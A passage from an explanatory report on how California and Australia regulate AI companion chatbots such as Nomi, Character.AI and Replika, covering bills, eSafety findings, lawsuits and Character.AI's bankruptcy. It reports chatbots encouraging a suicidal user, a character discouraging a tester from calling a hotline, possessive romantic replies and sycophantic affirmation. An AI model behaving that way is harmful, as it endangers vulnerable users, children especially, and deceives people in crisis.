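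Newsom objected that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, as Newsday (2025) reported. The words "foreseeably capable" make that a reasonable fear. If users can easily jailbreak every major language model, as Glimpse AI had claimed, harmful output from any of them is foreseeable, and companies could be sure of complying only by excluding children. Supporters who thought children should not use companions at all had little reason to object to that outcome.

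In early 2026, Common Sense and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. A coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups objected to its content and the process. Children Now, an advocacy group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the measure had "numerous loopholes". By April, the two sponsors had paused the effort, and legislators were building on its framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023.

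### SB 1119 and a duty of care toward children

Newsom signed SB 1119, written by Padilla, on 10 September 2026. A case involving ChatGPT drove the law, which is formally named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. "What happened to Adam Raine is not an edge case; it is a warning," Bauer-Kahan said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

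The central requirements of SB 1119 come close to a "duty of care", meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users, though the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) never uses the phrase. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. These include foreseeable physical harm and severe, foreseeable psychological harm. The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk it finds.

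In the Common Sense exchange about a trip into the woods, the supposed teenager had not mentioned suicide, so SB 243's protocol might never apply. SB 1119 would require a company that found this chatbot behaviour in its own testing to do something reasonable about it before release.

The duty has two weak points. First, it covers only the risks that the operator identifies, so a careless assessment leads to a smaller duty. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, had objected to the same limit in AB 2023. Second, only public prosecutors can enforce the assessment duty, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents cannot sue over a poor assessment, though they can sue for actual harm when the operator breaks more specific rules, such as those on crisis response and default settings.

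Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and push notifications stay off. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the bot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or encouraging emotional reliance. This requirement would cover the possessive Nomi reply about a real boyfriend, which a filter for banned subjects would miss.

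The text requires an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick connection to a crisis line. Lecher reported that operators must alert parents, but the crisis-line option means they don't always have to. That could protect a child who would be in more danger if a parent knew.

Outside audits also return, with the first due by January 2029. But operators with gross revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and Glimpse AI is small enough that it is very likely exempt.

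### Age checks for an adults-only app

An operator that bars children is exempt from the risk assessment and most of the specific rules. It must still determine users' ages or else apply the child protections to everyone. Applying them to everyone would be nearly impossible for Nomi, because it would mean limiting romance on an app whose users mostly want a romantic companion. An adults-only operator must also publish a description of how it checks age.

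The main method comes from AB 1043, a separate California law of 2025. A parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age bracket, and from 2027 the device will pass that bracket to apps. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the signal does not identify the user, and developers must treat it as the main evidence of age. If a parent had set up the 15-year-old's phone, an app could no longer rely on the false birth date alone. The signal would be wrong if the phone were registered to an adult.

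Having a device send an age bracket also addresses much of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's concern that age verification threatens everyone's privacy, because a bracket reveals far less than a passport scan. It is close to the anonymity-preserving check Cardinell said he would accept, so he has less reason to rely on self-declaration. However, when the signal does not establish a user's age bracket, operators must fall back on age rules in another state law, so the privacy concern remains.

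SB 1119 may leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors who use companion chatbots. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties should end on 1 January 2027, but the rules that replace them begin on 1 July. In between, the state's companion-chatbot laws may not require break reminders for children or measures against explicit images. The crisis protocol for users of every age remains in force.

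### The three bills that stalled

AB 2023 passed the Assembly in May 2026 with support from Common Sense Media, whose *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023 to Protect Children* (2026) also backed SB 1119. On 30 August, the Senate moved AB 2023 to the inactive file at Padilla's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). Padilla probably no longer needed the bill, since SB 1119 covered the same issues and was about to pass.

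SB 300, another Padilla bill, would have replaced actual knowledge that a user is a minor with constructive knowledge, according to LegiList. A company would also have owed the extra duties if it should have known, which would have made it much harder to ignore a teenager who mentioned being 15 in the chat. The Senate passed the bill 38–0, but CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) shows that it went to the Assembly's inactive file on the same day as AB 2023. SB 300 had little left to amend, because SB 1119 deletes the known-minor duties altogether. Neither SB 300 nor AB 2023 became law before the two-year session ended.

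AB 1988 was the bill closest to Nowatzki's request, and it would have protected adults as well as children. After detecting a first credible sign that a user meant to harm themselves or others, an operator would have had to show a warning and the 988 line. A second sign within 72 hours would have stopped the bot until a human moderator reviewed the conversation. The bill would have required operators to judge such signs in context and not by keywords alone, which addressed the problem of indirect language.

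The Assembly passed AB 1988, but in June 2026 its author, Gail Pellerin, cancelled three scheduled hearings in a Senate committee. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) still listed it as awaiting committee approval on 3 July. The bill set no deadline for the moderator's review, so a small company without night staff might have left a frightened user with a silent companion for hours. The 988 link would have stayed on the screen, but someone who had turned to a Nomi because they couldn't face talking to a person might not have used it.

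## What Nomi, Character.AI and Replika changed by December 2026

The fullest account of Nomi's safeguards comes from Australia, where the online safety regulator, eSafety, can legally require companies to answer its questions. On 16 October 2025, three days after Newsom signed SB 243, eSafety sent notices to Glimpse AI, Character.AI and two other companion services, Chai and Chub AI. Each had to describe the safeguards it had in place from July to September 2025. eSafety published a summary of the answers in March 2026.

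### Nomi's answers to eSafety

| Safeguard, July to September 2025 | Nomi | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety staff | None, out of 7 staff | 37, including 11 contracted moderators |
| Referral to help after detecting self-harm in a user's message | No | Yes |
| Age checks | Self-declaration, app-store age ratings or both | Self-declaration, app-store age ratings or both |
| Share of models with a self-harm check on users' prompts | 50%, not including Nomi's proprietary model | All |

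The 50 per cent figure probably makes Nomi look better than it should. A companion service runs several models, some for conversation and others for pictures or video. Glimpse AI said that it used keyword blocklists on some of its image and video models, but that its proprietary model had no check on prompts about self-harm. Since Nomi's conversations run on an in-house model, the unchecked model was probably the one used for conversation.

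Glimpse AI explained this by telling eSafety that it considered detecting a user's feelings "a task intrinsically learned" in training, and that a well-trained model was better at noticing distress and responding with empathy. A model may well catch hints that a word list misses, but it also has to respond safely. In his second test, Nowatzki wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, and the bot still encouraged him.

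The company also had no current figures to support its confidence in its tools. It said it had stopped recording error rates for some and did not know the rates for others. It reported that thousands of beta testers had tested the proprietary model for self-harm and child abuse material, and that it had held back models that failed its red-teaming on self-harm. It had no dedicated safety employee but said that staff spent time on safety.

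Glimpse AI confirmed two user reports about self-harm in those three months, compared with 642 at Character.AI. Nomi has far fewer users, and the counts covered only reports of breaches of each service's terms. Nomi's terms at the time did not specifically prohibit using the service to get instructions for suicide, so the low number is poor evidence that Nomi rarely gave such instructions.

eSafety did not test any of these answers. The admissions are fairly safe to believe, since a company has little reason to invent a lack of safety staff. Glimpse AI's claims about what its training achieves need more caution.

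eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 and found that 0.3 per cent had ever used Nomi and 5 per cent had used Character.AI. The Nomi figure is about six children, too few for a reliable national estimate, but it shows that some children used an adults-only app.

### What Nomi changed afterwards

After September 2025, Glimpse AI added a permanent hidden instruction to every Nomi's "Boundaries" section, telling the model to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. A bot on the default settings, like the one in Nowatzki's second test, would now start with this instruction. The instruction should also apply when a bot sends the first message, but nobody outside the company has published a test of that.

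The hidden instruction changes the company's position. In early 2025, its support specialist refused to put "any censorship" on the AI's language, which the instruction now restricts. But the instruction works only if the same model obeys it, and a long role-play can lead a model away from its instructions. A separate classifier would provide a second check when that happens.

The instruction also does not provide a crisis line. At the beginning of 2025, Nowatzki had asked for a 988 notice, but up to eight months later the service still did not refer users to help. The improvements that Glimpse AI reported after eSafety's notice include better detection of self-harm material, but eSafety does not list referrals among them.

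California's SB 243 has required a referral and a published crisis protocol since January 2026. eSafety's guide to Nomi includes company-supplied links to Nomi's terms, privacy policy, complaints policy and support pages, but no link to a crisis protocol. The guide is for Australian families, so the company may have published a protocol for Californians elsewhere.

On age, Glimpse AI committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", according to eSafety's announcement of the findings, which gives no method or date.

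Under Australian codes that took effect on 9 March 2026, a companion chatbot must either stop producing sexually explicit material or use appropriate age assurance, which means more than asking users to declare their age. It must also offer crisis and mental health information. A company that defies a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Nomi allows explicit conversation, so it needs a working age check to serve Australians lawfully. Chub AI withdrew from the country instead, and Chai stopped offering free chat there.

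App stores may do some of the age checking. In February 2026, Apple announced tighter age checks for Australians who download adult apps. But Ciriello had used Nomi's web version, which app stores do not control.

In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (May 2026), Cardinell described sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the hardest problem in companion AI. He said that models lack an "internal concept of truth" and affirm whatever a user tells them, which is a strong reason for the company not to rely on the model alone.

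Cardinell does not seem indifferent to the danger. He told The Banner that members of his extended family had died by suicide, and that their deaths had made him think about how AI could improve mental health.

### Character.AI's free-speech defence

Character.AI changed more than Nomi did, and made its changes while defending itself in court. In Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, the judge let the claim go ahead despite the company's free-speech defence. Axios wrote that courts were treating the chatbot as a product, not as protected speech. This matters because a manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a defective product, while the First Amendment makes it much harder to win damages over speech.

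The ruling decides less than Axios' summary implies, because an early decision by one trial judge does not bind other courts and the settlement prevented an appeal. Court filings unsealed on 7 January 2026 disclosed an agreement in principle to end Garcia's suit and four related ones, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, listed Character.AI's two co-founders, Google and its parent Alphabet among the defendants likely to settle.

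The settlement terms are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the families obtained safety promises as well as money. Settling with families also does not stop states from suing Character.AI. Kentucky's attorney general was the first to do so, according to fathomai's *The Governance Gap in Companion Chatbots*.

### Crisis pop-ups and the end of chat for minors

Character.AI's crisis pop-up, in place by April 2025, appeared only when triggered, and the bot could still argue against it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalled that shortly after Garcia sued, her outlet, Futurism, had found many characters on the service devoted to suicide, some of them presented as experts in preventing it. When a tester told one character that they wanted human help, it acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

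Character.AI's protections had become more elaborate by September 2025, at least for teenagers. The company told eSafety that it referred users of any age to help when a message matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. For under-18s, a classifier also checked the bot's replies and could trigger a referral. Teenagers used a separate model with stricter filters and got a notice after an hour's use, and parents had tools to see some of their activity. An adult who hinted at suicide without using a listed term might still get no referral.

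On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s by 25 November and limit their time on the service until then, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported. The company's chief executive said that safety for users under 18 had to be regulated. The change apparently took longer in Australia, where eSafety dates both the end of chat for minors and the start of age assurance to early 2026.

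Of the four companies that answered eSafety, Character.AI had described the most protection for teenagers, yet it still decided that they should not have open-ended chat. This is some evidence that better filters alone cannot make companion chatbots suitable for children, although the lawsuits against the company may also have influenced its decision.

Closing one service to teenagers may send them to a worse one. An advocate whose organisation had heard from hundreds of people about chatbot harms told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that smaller competitors were capturing Character.AI's former users, and called it "a race to the bottom". No figures show how many of the users who moved were children. The risk is still a good argument for age rules that apply to every service, because a company that acts alone mainly loses customers.

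### Bankruptcy and the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". By the company's own account, the lawsuits contributed but were not the only cause. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasised how much cash the service was burning. The bankruptcy does not prove that safety rules make companion chatbots unaffordable.

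The proposed sale then raised a new safety concern because the company's assets included users' conversations. Attorneys general from 42 states moved to block it. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI named it in court papers. A judge made the company reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder.

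Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from an opening offer of $10 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI said that the buyer would keep the service running and that adults' chat histories would move with it. It promised not to transfer any accounts or data belonging to under-18s.

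The company can keep that promise only for users it knows are under 18. If a teenager gave a false birth date years ago and no later check caught it, the records would show an adult, and the buyer could receive that teenager's private conversations. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

### Replika since 2025

Kuyda stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025 to start another company, and Dmytro Klochko took over. She remained an adviser and defended the service in an October 2025 interview with Rödder that appears in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026).

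Italy had fined Replika earlier that year for breaking European data protection law, a penalty Rödder put at five million dollars. Kuyda said the matter was resolved and had mainly concerned "simple things", such as whether the service had an age gate. Replika has had one since 2023. But when Rödder pointed out that she had only needed to state her age, not prove it, Kuyda did not dispute this.

Kuyda defended self-declaration by saying that most users were over 30 and that people did not want to hand over identity documents, which Replika would then have to store. The worry about storage is reasonable, but she had just described a test version of Replika that can connect to a user's email, calendar, chats and purchases. A company prepared to handle all that cannot easily argue that proof of age is too sensitive to store.

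On suicide and self-harm, Kuyda said that safety filters "have to exist" and that newer models detected dangerous situations earlier. She said that Replika had a strong safety team but could not guarantee that a user would never die as Setzer had. She did not describe what a user in crisis sees. eSafety did not send Replika a notice, so there are no answers to compare with Nomi's and Character.AI's.

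Replika offers intimate conversation only to paying users. Rödder suggested that this might tie users more closely to the app, and Kuyda answered, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" She also said that only a small number of people used Replika for romance, although in 2023 she had estimated that perhaps 40 per cent wanted a romantic partner. Users' habits may have changed after that year's restrictions, but she gave no figures to show it.

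She told Rödder that she didn't like legislation such as California's and that the industry should set standards, working with researchers.

### How the three compare

| | Nomi | Character.AI | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Trained behaviour and a hidden instruction; no referral in mid-2025 | Referral to help when a message matches a list of terms | Safety filters, according to Kuyda |
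| Age checks | Self-declaration; the company has promised more | Self-declaration in 2025; age assurance in Australia since early 2026 | Self-declaration in late 2025 |
| Sexual content | Allows explicit conversation | Filters it, more strictly for minors | Intimate conversation for paying users |
| Attitude to regulation | Cardinell accepts age gates that preserve anonymity | Its chief executive called for regulation to protect minors | Kuyda prefers industry standards |

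Company size explains some of these differences. A company of seven cannot employ 37 safety staff, and eSafety thought that even Character.AI had too few for its number of users. But size is a poor excuse for the missing crisis referral. Glimpse AI already ran classifiers and blocklists on some of its models, and showing a hotline number when one of them flags a message would not take a large team. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they both personally review flagged content. Size does not explain Nomi's age checks either, since Replika, which claims more than 30 million users, relied on the same honour system.

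Lawsuits fit the history of Character.AI's changes better. The company pointed to new features for teenagers when two more families sued in December 2024, and it ended open-ended chat for minors after further suits. By then, however, it was also under pressure from governments. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven companies in September 2025, including Character.AI but neither Nomi nor Replika, according to fathomai. SB 243 and eSafety's notice both came within roughly two weeks before Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. The lawsuits probably mattered most, because they threatened the company with damages for harm that had already happened, but the timing alone cannot prove this.

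Regulators had the clearer effect on Nomi and Replika. After months of bad publicity, Nomi's users still had no crisis referral. Nomi added the hidden instruction and made its promise on age checks after questions from eSafety, although SB 243 was about to take effect and may have contributed. Replika added an age gate in the same year that Italy complained it had none, but anybody can pass it by entering a false birth date.

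Nomi and Replika, the two adult services, have probably been so slow to go beyond self-declaration for financial reasons. Most of Nomi's users want a romantic companion, and Replika charges for intimacy. A strict age check would turn away some adults who do not want their identity connected with that kind of conversation. Character.AI filtered sexual content, so it had less of that business to lose, but it gave up teenage users when it closed its chats to them.
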